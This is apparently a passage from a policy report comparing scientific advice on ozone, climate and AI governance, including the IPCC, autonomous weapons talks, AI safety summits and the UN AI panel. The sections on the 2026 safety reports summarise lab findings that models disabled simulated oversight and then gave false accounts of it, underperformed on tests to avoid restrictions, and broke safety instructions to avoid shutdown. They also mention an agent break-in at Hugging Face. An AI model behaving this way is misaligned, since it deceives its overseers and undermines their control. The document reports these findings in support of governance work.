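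His account is hard to test. The membership list in UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* includes Rowland, Molina, Farman and Watson, but also Richard Benedick, who led the American negotiators. If an official counts as a member once the scientists have persuaded him, the community has influence almost by definition.

Karen Litfin, another political scientist, disagreed with Haas in *Ozone Discourses* (1994). She found that many of the scientists avoided recommending policy and that both sides in the negotiation used the same findings, the Americans to argue for deep cuts and the Europeans to argue for waiting. She gives more weight to "knowledge brokers", often middle-ranking officials, who chose which facts to emphasise and how to present them. For example, the agency's 85% figure moved the discussion from uncertain forecasts of ozone loss to the amount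 of chlorine in the air, which was much easier to calculate. Litfin also thinks the hole influenced negotiators even though they had agreed to set it aside, because precaution seemed more reasonable to them after they saw it.

The timing fits Litfin's account better than Haas's, since governments acted before scientists had agreed on what caused the ozone hole. But some of her knowledge brokers also belong to Haas's community, and both accounts depend on officials having a body of research to draw on.

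A third explanation is that the treaty was cheap. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) argue that CFCs were becoming less profitable, that DuPont had already identified promising alternatives, and that international rules offered the company new and better markets. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, notes that the chemical industry first opposed binding rules, then supported them and raced to sell the substitutes. The US Environmental Protection Agency also estimated in 1988 that the protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer.

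Cost explains why governments moved so fast after 1987 better than it explains why they started. DuPont had largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when the threat of regulation faded, and resumed in 1986, when the threat returned. Both that threat and the estimate of the benefits of regulation came from the research. Science gave governments a reason to regulate, and the substitutes then made regulation affordable. Developing countries also needed money to switch, and the parties provided it through a fund in 1990.

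### How the climate panel produces a report

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. Its members are 195 governments, and scientists write its reports. The panel does no original research but assesses what others have published, in cycles of five to seven years. Each cycle has three main reports, on the physical science, on impacts and adaptation, and on ways to cut emissions. A report takes several years to go through these steps:

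1. Governments agree on an outline, chapter by chapter.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and a bureau of elected scientists chooses among them. Hundreds of authors take part, and the panel pays none of them.
3. Outside experts review the first draft, and experts and governments review the second. For the 2021 report on physical science, 234 authors had to answer about 78,000 comments.
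4. Government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Authors sit in the room and can reject wording that the chapters do not support.
5. The delegates accept the full chapters as a whole, without rewriting them.

The panel may describe the effects of a policy but not recommend one, a rule that officials express as policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive.

Authors must also use a fixed vocabulary for uncertainty. They state their confidence in a finding on a five-step scale from very low to very high, according to how strong the evidence is and how far experts agree. Where they can estimate a probability, they use set terms. "Likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "extremely likely" at least 95%. The vocabulary makes it possible to follow one conclusion through five reports:

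| Report | Have people caused recent warming? | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | The balance of evidence suggests "a discernible human influence" | No probability given |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases likely caused most of it | At least 66% |
| 2007 | Very likely | At least 90% |
| 2013 | Human influence extremely likely the main cause | At least 95% |
| 2021 | Human influence on warming "unequivocal" | Stated as fact |

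Readers do not always understand the terms as intended. In a 2009 study by the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues, many people took "very likely" to mean much less than 90%.

### What line-by-line approval adds and costs

Once delegates approve a summary, all governments recognise its findings as a factual basis, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Klimawandel* (2026). This helps people who need to argue with a reluctant government. Hindustan Times' *Ahead of COP31, an impasse over when the next big climate warning* reports that the International Court of Justice relied primarily on IPCC reports in its July 2025 opinion on what states owe each other over climate change. At the 2023 climate summit, nearly 200 countries agreed to move away from fossil fuels in a deal that drew on the panel's previous report, according to TRT World's *Countries alarmed as US withdrawal delays key UN climate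 assessment*.

Governments can approve a scientific summary and still dislike what it says. In October 2018 they approved every line of the summary of a special report on 1.5°C of warming, which they had requested. Two months later, at the climate conference in Katowice, they could not agree whether to "welcome" the report or merely "note" it (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2026). The objectors could refuse to welcome the report, but after approving its summary they would have found it much harder to claim that the findings were false.

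The procedure also has drawbacks, and the best-documented example is the approval meeting in Berlin in April 2014. The economist Robert Stavins, who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained in an open letter to the report's co-chairs that delegates had removed almost 75% of the section summarising that chapter. Many of the delegates were also negotiators in the climate talks, and they would approve only text that made no government uncomfortable. They also deleted figures that grouped countries' emissions by income and showed emissions growing fast in upper-middle-income countries. The cooperation chapter and the income data stayed in the full report, which few ministers read.

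Some of the caution comes from the authors. The 2007 report projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, but left out any future acceleration of ice flowing off Greenland and Antarctica because the models could not yet simulate it. The authors disclosed this omission, but many readers treated the range as complete. The checking also does not catch every mistake. One chapter published in 2007 claimed that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, which was badly wrong. The panel tightened its procedures after an outside review in 2010.

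The climate panel's record fits poorly with the linear model, in which agreement on facts leads to agreement on policy. *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026) credits the panel's findings with contributing to the 1.5°C goal in the 2015 Paris Agreement. But in 2024, the world's average temperature was more than 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels for the first time. Governments had agreed on what the danger was but not on who should pay to reduce it, and unlike CFCs, fossil fuels had no cheap substitute in the 1990s.

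### The American withdrawal

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations. His administration called them "wasteful, ineffective, and harmful", according to Columbia Law School's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations* (2026). The Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) lists the IPCC and the UN climate convention but not the ozone treaties. The United States gave the year's notice required by the climate convention on 27 February, so its withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' depositary notice, *United States of America* (2026).

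The IPCC is not a treaty and has no formal procedure for leaving. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the American exit explains that a government can instead skip the meetings, nominate no authors and pay nothing, and the United States had been doing all three since 2025. That year's session in Hangzhou was the first it had missed since 1988. NASA also ended its contract for staff supporting the working group on cutting emissions. Still, 55 authors from American institutions are working on the next reports, because other bodies nominated them and universities and charities are helping with their travel.

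The United States has given up its say over the wording of IPCC reports. Pielke (2026) argues in *Leaving the IPCC and UNFCCC is Bad for the United States* that this is against the administration's interests, because the country helped to create the panel as a check on exaggerated claims. The American absence may also weaken the reports, since a later government could say the United States never approved them.

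The loss of money is easier to measure. The United States had provided about $67 million over the panel's history, around 30% of all contributions. After the Bangkok session in March 2026, the panel's chair, Jim Skea, said he had no "existential angst" about the funding gap, according to Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*. But Lowy Institute's *An IPCC funding crisis threatens the Asia-Pacific* (2026) reports that he had warned at that meeting that money could run out by 2028. By October he was saying that contributions of 3.5 million Swiss francs a year put the current reports at risk, and that the panel would need more than 5.8 million unless it cut spending sharply.

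### A deadlock over dates

The panel's other problem began in 2024, before the American order. Governments have been unable to agree when to publish its next three reports. Many want all three ready for November 2028, when the parties to the Paris Agreement will finish their second "global stocktake", a review of progress held every five years. India, Saudi Arabia, Russia and others want the reports on impacts and on cutting emissions to follow in 2029.

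Opponents of a fast schedule say it would shut out scientists in poorer countries, who have less time for unpaid work and fewer resources to publish research that the climate panel could cite. Kenya, which exports little oil, has made the same case. Supporters of the earlier date suspect that countries dependent on fossil fuels are stalling. Nieuws.nl's *IPCC bereikt akkoord over budget voor 2027* reports that Bart van den Hurk, a co-chair of the panel's work on impacts, suspects deliberate delay. Both complaints could be justified, since a government can make a fair argument about inclusion because delay suits its oil industry.

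Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that the October 2026 session in Addis Ababa was the sixth to fail. According to taz's *Verhandlungen über IPCC-Bericht*, opponents held out until delegates from smaller countries had to go home. Attendance was already a weakness of a body that claims to speak for all governments. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) counted representatives of only 89 member countries at the session in Lima a year earlier.

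*Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) sets out the four schedules that were still under consideration. Two would finish all three reports by October 2028, and the other two would run into 2029. She also notes that the technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028. Under all four schedules, only the physical science report would appear before then. The two faster schedules would still give ministers the other reports before their November summit, but with very little time to use them.

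At a resumed online session that ended on 4 December, governments agreed a budget for 2027 but put off the decision on dates until a meeting in Singapore in March (Carbon Brief, *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks*, 2026). Skea had said in April that publishing everything by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026. Robert Vautard, a co-chair, called the panel's announcement that work could continue "optimistic" and even "misleading", because the conditions would be so difficult.

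### What would work for secret or private technology?

The ozone treaty's voting rule would suit a fast-moving technology. Governments could agree once on what to limit and how to change the limits, then tighten them by vote without ratifying a new treaty each time. They would probably accept this less readily for weapons, because losing a vote could endanger their security, which is not a risk with refrigerants.

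The climate panel's timetable would not suit AI, because systems change within months and a report that took five years to write would describe systems no longer in use. The panel's uncertainty vocabulary is easy to borrow, at least for findings with enough evidence behind them, but its rule of assessing published research is less useful when the most important results belong to a company or a weapons laboratory. Line-by-line approval also becomes riskier when the subject is secret. If a delegate wants to delete a sentence about income groups, he has to argue with authors who know the data. But he may be the only person in the room who knows whether a sentence about his own country's secret programme is true.

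Independent measurement may be the hardest feature to reproduce for AI. Farman needed nobody's permission to measure ozone over Antarctica. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and in 2019 others used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. China tightened enforcement and the emissions fell. Outsiders can test a released AI system, but an unreleased one emits nothing they could sample from another country.

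The technical committees show one way to get knowledge out of private companies. Engineers from the chemical industry cooperated because their employers expected limits on their products, wanted to influence those limits and hoped to sell the replacements. An AI developer might have the first two reasons, but it would have a harder time finding a substitute to sell for its most capable system.

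## How has scientific advice on AI reached governments outside the United Nations panel?

Governments' treaty discussions of AI began with weapons, years before chatbots made AI widely familiar. Since 2014, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers, have discussed machines that choose their own targets. A second route for scientific advice opened in 2023, when Britain invited governments and AI companies to a summit on safety. The summit led to a regular scientific report and a network of government institutes that test AI models, both of which predate the UN's scientific panel on AI.

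### A group of experts made up of diplomats

Once switched on, a lethal autonomous weapon picks a target and attacks without further human approval. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) explains that the person who launched it may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. Some of these weapons use no AI, and many military drones are not autonomous, because a remote operator decides when to fire.

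The treaty's members first held three informal meetings from 2014 to 2016 and invited specialists to speak. At the first meeting, the roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that machines might one day obey the laws of war better than frightened or angry soldiers do. Noel Sharkey, another roboticist, replied that he saw no prospect of a machine reliably telling a civilian from a fighter.

In December 2016 the members assigned the subject to a Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in November 2017. Despite the name, most of the speakers are diplomats. Any member state can send a delegation, usually led by its disarmament ambassador or a deputy, and delegates state their government's position. Military lawyers and engineers often attend to advise them. Outside scientists and campaigners can attend and speak but have no part in decisions.

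This suited the group's job of finding wording that governments could accept, since a computer scientist has no authority to accept a legal duty on her country's behalf. In 2019 the group produced eleven guiding principles. Under a mandate from 2023, it had to work out, by consensus, the elements of an instrument, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. But the treaty has no equivalent of the Scientific Advisory Board that serves the chemical weapons ban, so nobody was assigned to find out, for example, how often targeting software mistakes a tractor for a tank.

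### The researchers' letters

AI researchers outside the group made their case in open letters. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with dangerous technologies, published a letter eventually signed by thousands of AI and robotics researchers. They expected autonomous weapons to become practical within years, and asked for a ban on offensive ones beyond meaningful human control. Their main argument, which resembled Matthew Meselson's case against germ weapons, was that autonomous weapons need no rare materials, so if one major power built them they would become cheap and reach terrorists and dictators.

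In August 2017, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies wrote to the treaty's members on the day the expert group had been due to meet for the first time. The UN had cancelled the meeting because some governments had not paid their dues.

The researchers' forecast was a good one. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that, according to activists, armed forces have already used drones able to strike on their own in some conflicts. Individual cases are hard to confirm because public information seldom shows how much a human did in an attack.

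The letters were less effective as advice. The signatories could not have prompted the talks, which began a year before the first letter, and they have not obtained a ban. Meselson had an easier case to make because American commanders doubted that germ weapons would work in battle, whereas few commanders who have watched the war in Ukraine doubt the value of drones.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon?

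The diplomats spent years on definitions. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, shows why they mattered. An operator sends it to an area, where it circles until it picks up a radar signal. It then dives onto the radar.

| Definition | What makes a weapon autonomous | Does the Harpy count? |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Department (2012) | Once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention | Yes, on most readings |
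| British forces (2017) | It understands a commander's broader intent and chooses its own course of action | No |
| China (2018) | It has five features, among them that nobody can stop it once it starts and that it learns in ways people did not expect | No |

A ban based on China's definition would forbid a weapon that hardly any army would want, because its own commander could not call it off. An engineer's description of how the Harpy works does not settle whether a treaty should cover it. Campaigners want the human's role described as "meaningful human control", while the United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", which would allow a commander to delegate more.

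### What the Review Conference decided

Before the treaty's Seventh Review Conference, in Geneva in November 2026, the group reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, then proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. About 100 countries supported such rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters, but the treaty's 128 members decide by consensus. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) attributes the deadlock mainly to objections from Russia, the United States and Israel, the main opponents of a binding instrument. If so, more research on what the weapons can do would probably not have ended the deadlock.

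Early on 21 November the delegates agreed that the group should "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years and recommend whether to make it binding. ABC Color described this as the opening of formal negotiations, while Khaama Press described it as a failure to open them. Consensus may have required ambiguous wording, as it did for the eight-nation memorandum on nuclear testing in 1962.

The International Committee of the Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity. It pointed out that 163 states had voiced support in a General Assembly committee the month before for negotiating an instrument (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). Those states could try to write a treaty through the Assembly, where no country has a veto, but the countries that make many of the weapons probably wouldn't join.

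### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The AI summits began with safety as the whole agenda, and later hosts added other subjects.

| Summit | Official name | Place of safety science |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | The main subject; governments commission a scientific report |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | One of three themes, with innovation and inclusion; an interim report is ready, and 16 companies promise to publish plans for managing severe risks |
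| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Part of one theme out of five |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | One of seven themes |

At Bletchley Park, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In Paris fifteen months later, the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement, and the British complained that it did too little on national security.

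The change came partly from competition between countries and partly from inviting more of them. Many governments that joined the later summits have no company building frontier models, and they worry most about being left out. In a foreword to the 2026 scientific report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, tied safety to open models and to fair access to data and computing power. Including more countries made the summits more legitimate in Cash and colleagues' sense, but it also made a report about risks from the most advanced systems less relevant to many participants. Switzerland will hold the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

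### Who has the last word on the *International AI Safety Report*

At Bletchley Park, governments asked the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead a review of what scientists knew about advanced AI. His team published an interim version in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Because a yearly report was too slow, the team also issued two short updates, one in October 2025 on new capabilities and what they meant for risk, and one that November on safeguards.

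Just over 30 people write the text, most of them from universities and research institutes. Outside specialists read early drafts. The next draft goes to the government-nominated advisory panel, to a group of senior researchers, and to civil society organisations and companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The writers decide which comments to use.

The nominees give only technical feedback and cannot veto a sentence. Bengio, as chair, has ultimate responsibility for the text. Bengio and colleagues follow the climate panel's rule of describing ways to manage risks without recommending a specific policy, but their report does not need line-by-line approval. It is therefore much faster to produce, and no delegate can remove an awkward finding, but no government has accepted the findings as its own.

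The International AI Safety Report is not fully independent of governments. Britain's AI Security Institute runs its secretariat jointly with Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal, and the British Crown owns the copyright. These arrangements do not give British ministers control over the text, but a suspicious government could cite them to call the report a British project.

### What the 2026 edition found

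The evidence of AI misuse is strongest for cyberattacks. Criminals and state-linked groups already use general-purpose AI in their operations, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. It is unclear whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

They were less sure about biological and chemical weapons. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. But a novice must also obtain the materials and handle them correctly, and researchers do not know how many people these difficulties stop.

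The writers reserve the term loss of control for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They think this would require three things:

- The system can undermine control, for instance by deceiving its overseers, copying itself or carrying out long plans.
- The system tends to use those abilities against people's intentions, either because someone directs it to or because its training went wrong.
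- People deploy it where it can do harm, such as in a power grid or with open access to cloud computing.

Most of the evidence concerns the first condition and comes from laboratories. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight system and then gave false accounts of what they had done. In other experiments, models did worse on tests of dangerous abilities after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions. Models have also become better at recognising when someone is testing them. Reassuring test results are therefore less reliable than they used to be, which is a serious problem for anyone hoping to verify an agreement by testing.

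The writers still concluded that current systems could not cause a loss of control, partly because AI agents kept failing at long tasks. They added that the length of task an agent could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019, a rate at which it more than triples between annual editions. The writers used evidence published before December 2025, so they could not consider the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. That incident did not meet their definition of loss of control, but a government relying on the February text would have had an outdated picture of what agents could do.

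### How the writers handle disagreement

Experts disagree most about loss of control. Bengio has himself warned that AI could threaten human existence, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him and Geoffrey Hinton, has dismissed such fears. The International AI Safety Report sets out the competing views instead of seeking a compromise. Some experts find human extinction plausible, while others think that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report attributes the dispute to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will behave and where people will use them.

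The report treats other disputes in much the same way. Some economists expect new jobs to replace the lost ones, while others expect wages and employment to fall if AI can do nearly everything more cheaply than people. The report uses four OECD scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, ranging from stagnation to rapid acceleration.

Reporting the disagreement is more useful to a minister than a bland compromise, because it shows which assumption to question. But "some experts" could mean a handful of people or half the field. The climate panel would attach a level of confidence from a fixed scale. Bengio's team could have surveyed experts and printed the numbers, though with so little evidence, a percentage might have looked more reliable than it was.

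### Which governments backed it

PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) reports more than 30 nominating "countries and international organisations". The 29 countries on the list include Britain, China, France, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine, but not the United States or Russia.

The US Department of Commerce was named on the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, the report's chair, confirmed that American officials commented on drafts of the second edition but declined to support the final version. They may have disliked the contents or been avoiding international commitments, since the United States was leaving other international bodies at the time.

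Saying that these governments "backed" the report also overstates their commitment. Each one nominated an adviser, and the report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent any government's views. The American refusal therefore weakened the report less than the American absence weakened the climate panel, where delegates approve the summary. Researchers at American universities still helped to write the report, and American companies reviewed it. But the United States government, which has authority over most of the leading AI companies, now has the least connection to the findings.

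### Testing institutes and their new names

Britain set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models directly, and the United States and others followed. In San Francisco in November 2024, nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which does not include China.

The institutes have tested the same models together to see whether they get the same results. If two governments measure a model's dangerous abilities differently, they cannot agree on a limit on them. Similarly, the Geneva talks of 1959 stalled partly because American and Soviet scientists could not agree on a seismograph or on which readings to count.

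In 2025 the British and American institutes and the international network all dropped the word "safety" from their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February, the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June, and the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December. The change may have helped to keep the Americans in the network. The seismologists who designed the test-ban network also survived a bad political period by sticking to measurement.

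### The American block on British testing

The British institute usually tests leading models before release, but it relies on companies being willing to share them. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report relayed by Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official said that the two developers were "American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

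The request led Anthropic to stop British officials from reviewing its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reports that neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies immediately responded to questions about this.

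Britain's AI testers, who are among the best equipped in the world, lost access to American models at the request of the United States and regained it because the United States reversed its position. Requiring an American review before any foreign one is defensible if the models could help with cyberattacks. But even a friendly government then cannot count on being able to check American claims about American models, and China would have much less chance of doing so.

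In September, before the reversal, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly that Britain wanted to be an "honest broker" in drafting a single set of global principles for frontier AI. LBC reports that he said the subject would be the main focus of Britain's G20 presidency. Roger Pielke used "honest broker" for an adviser who expands the options, which is nearly the opposite of drafting a single set of principles.

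### Traces in law and in products

The summits' clearest trace in law is a phrase from the Bletchley declaration, which warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The same words appear in recital 110 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, where legislators attribute the concern to "international approaches". Shared wording like this is evidence of influence that is missing for most track-two meetings. Recitals explain a law and impose no duties themselves, but the EU's 2025 code of practice for AI companies asks those with the most advanced models to assess the risk of loss of control.

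The *International AI Safety Report* could not have influenced the recital, which was written first. The report may have influenced the code, but its influence is hard to separate from Bengio's own, since he also chaired one of the groups that drafted the code. PR Newswire's announcement of the 2026 edition said the findings would inform discussions in New Delhi. This was the organisers' hope, and it does not show that any delegation changed its position.

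The testing institutes have a more direct effect, but on products rather than policy. In 2025 American government testers found flaws that would let an attacker take over OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, and the company fixed them within one business day. British testers have similarly told OpenAI and Anthropic about weaknesses in the companies' safeguards.

American policy changed on 9 October 2026, two days before the news about British testing, when Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Bengio and colleagues had listed incident reporting among the useful ways to manage risk, and the scientists at the Venice dialogue had proposed it in 2024. But the announcement also came three months after the Hugging Face break-in, which would have been reason enough for the requirement even without the scientists' advice.

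## What has the United Nations scientific panel on AI done so far?

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess the technology for every member state, whereas the AI summits and the network of testing institutes included only governments that chose to join. The panel first met in March 2026. By December it had published a preliminary report, a study of the Hugging Face break-in and a paper on testing AI in local languages. This was fast for a UN body, but it is hard to find a government decision that depended on any of these publications.

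### How the panel came about

In 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres convened a temporary group of experts, the High-Level Advisory Body on AI. According to Leila Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, the group spent nearly a year looking for gaps in the international discussion and concluded that the discussion needed a basis in scientific fact. In its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the group proposed a scientific panel to supply the facts and a global dialogue where governments would discuss them. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, UN members promised to create both.

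The General Assembly kept the promise on 26 August 2025, when it adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus. The resolution set up both the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting where the panel can present its findings to governments. Members of the biological weapons treaty have argued for far longer over a similar body. The AI panel was probably easier to accept because it came without a treaty, inspectors or trade rules.

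### Forty members without powers

An open call in autumn 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. Guterres recommended 40 applicants, and the General Assembly appointed them. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, the UN looked first for outstanding expertise, then a balance of disciplines, regions, sexes and levels of development. Governments could nominate people but not appoint them. No country may have more than two members, and China, Germany and the United States have two each.

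Members serve in a personal capacity for three years, until February 2029. At their first meeting they elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Bengio also leads the *International AI Safety Report*, and Ressa is a Filipino journalist who has won the Nobel Peace Prize.

The panel must produce a report each year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It may also publish briefs on subjects it chooses, set up working groups, consult outside experts and update the General Assembly up to twice a year. It reviews existing research and may not prescribe policy. The UN doesn't review or approve its findings, and government delegates can't strike out sentences, as they can at the climate panel. But the AI panel can't make a company or a government show it anything.

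Members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. The *FAQ* does not mention a duty to stand aside. That matters because some members come from industry, including Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba's cloud-computing business, and Joëlle Barral, who has led research at Google DeepMind. Without such people, the panel would know much less about how companies build these systems, so disclosure is a reasonable compromise, provided that outsiders can see what members disclose.

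The panel's funding is less clear. The UN's digital technology office coordinates the secretariat, with staff from the UN's telecommunication and education agencies. The panel also acknowledges donors, so it depends at least partly on gifts. That can be risky. The climate panel, for example, ran into difficulties after the United States stopped paying.

Resolution 79/325 limits both the panel and the Dialogue to "the non-military domain". The panel therefore leaves out autonomous weapons and any misuse of chemistry and biology that involves armed forces. Governments would probably not have agreed to a wider scope. The boundary is awkward, though, because an AI system that finds flaws in software is equally useful to a criminal and to an army, and the panel can assess only the criminal's use.

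### The American vote against

The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and more than 70 of the UN's 193 member states abstained or did not vote.

American diplomats argued that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate and competence, and said the United States would not give up authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. This followed a general policy of rejecting central control and global governance of AI, which Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, had stated to the Security Council in September 2025.

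The panel cannot govern anything, so the objection, taken literally, doesn't apply to it. But if a UN body finds that companies' safeguards are inadequate, other governments have a better argument for regulating those companies, the most important of which are American. The two American members, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, serve as individuals, so the US government's opposition did not keep American scientists off the panel.

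China voted for the appointments. It wants the UN to be the main channel for AI governance and has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. China gives up little by supporting the panel, because the panel cannot inspect Chinese companies or discuss military AI. European governments also voted in favour, although the EU already has its own binding AI law.

Developing countries had the most to gain from the panel. It cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. Few of these countries have the staff or equipment to test an advanced model, so a free assessment from a body that includes their own scientists is more useful to them than to Britain or the United States.

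### The *Preliminary Report*

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026, 120 days after its first meeting. The report covers seven fields, from the science of AI to child safety, and its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI systems can do.

The members describe the text as a "broad consensus" and do not expect any one of them to endorse every point. They call their agreement "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "not unanimous". Not requiring full agreement let forty people from very different fields finish in four months and kept any single member from blocking a finding.

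The panel describes two ways in which the gap between AI's improving abilities and the methods for managing its risks could lead to catastrophe. AI might give inexperienced people the skill to carry out serious attacks, for example with computer code or biotechnology. People might also lose control of highly autonomous systems, because reliable methods for keeping control do not exist. The panel says that science cannot guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and that evidence of agents violating them is accumulating. In laboratory experiments, some systems broke their safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

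A missing guarantee is weaker evidence than it may sound. Science cannot guarantee that a bridge will stand either, but engineers can show that it is very likely to. The panel's real point is that nobody can yet do the same for an AI agent, because the available tests are poor:

- The companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and mostly decide which results government experts see.
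- A model may have memorised the answers during training.
- The best models get nearly full marks on many tests, which can then no longer tell a very capable model from a better one.
- Models sometimes recognise a test, a problem that Bengio and colleagues had already reported.

The panel also describes how the danger could grow. Developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code, and some forecasters expect this to speed up progress and make later systems harder to control. In one set of tests, AI agents did better than human researchers on research tasks of up to two hours, but their success rate fell on eight-hour tasks. The panel treats these results as a minimum for what current models can do, because models have improved since the tests.

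The members give no probability or date for a catastrophe. The co-chairs spoke more strongly at the launch. In the press release (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), Ressa said the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" were too high. Whether a risk is too high depends on what people are willing to accept, and the panel has no special authority to decide that.

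### What the panel could not say

The members list several subjects on which they cannot yet draw confident conclusions. Some of these are central to any negotiation:

| Subject | What the evidence shows | What the panel could not say |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations fell by about 15% relative to others; Danish data show almost no effect | What the overall effect on employment will be |
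| Productivity | AI helps with well-defined tasks such as writing and coding | Whether these gains will add up to growth across the economy |
| Chemical and biological misuse by private groups | AI is lowering the expertise that an attacker needs | How large the danger is, and under what conditions it could lead to a deliberate pandemic |
| Rules and standards for AI | More than 40 types exist | Whether they work |

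The gap about rules is awkward for diplomats because the panel cannot tell them which existing measures to copy. The list of gaps does not include loss of control, although the panel had no way to estimate how likely it is.

### How well does the report hold up?

The panel is supposed to record disagreement as well as consensus, but it does this unevenly. The economic forecasts it gives range from a productivity gain of less than 1% over ten years to a tenfold rise in output with falling wages, and it explains that the forecasters disagree mainly about how labour markets will absorb AI. It does not set out the case that humans are unlikely to lose control of AI in the same way, though some prominent researchers think the danger is remote. A reader cannot tell whether the members agreed about this risk or left their disagreement out.

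It also uses no fixed scale of confidence, and findings from controlled trials appear near predictions about the distant future. The journalist Olivia Le Poidevin reported that the panel foresees self-improving AI embedded more deeply in the economy, but the panel lists this among possible long-term developments without saying how likely it is.

Some errors suggest haste. The summary says that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, while the main text says that roughly 60% of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. The panel also describes a 1,000% increase in security fixes for the Firefox browser, from between 20 and 30 a month to 423, but those figures imply an increase of at least 1,300%. Neither mistake affects the main conclusions, but a hostile government could easily quote both against the panel.

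The panel has not strictly kept its promise to avoid prescribing policy either. It writes that the new generation of AI agents "demands action" and that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems. It also suggests a fund proposed by Guterres may help poorer countries and calls a UN-based platform a promising place for talks with AI developers. This advice may be sound, but the panel's secretariat is part of the UN, and a government that already suspects the UN of seeking more power over AI will notice that the panel recommends giving it a larger role.

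Another problem is that the panel depends on AI companies for evidence. Its most striking evidence on cyberattacks is Anthropic's own report that one of its models found a 27-year-old flaw in an operating system known for its security. The panel had to rely on developers' goodwill, as it complains other outsiders do.

Critics could also ask why the world needs both this assessment and the one by Bengio and colleagues, which the panel cites repeatedly. The two bodies share a chair and many sources, so their agreement on a finding does not independently confirm it.

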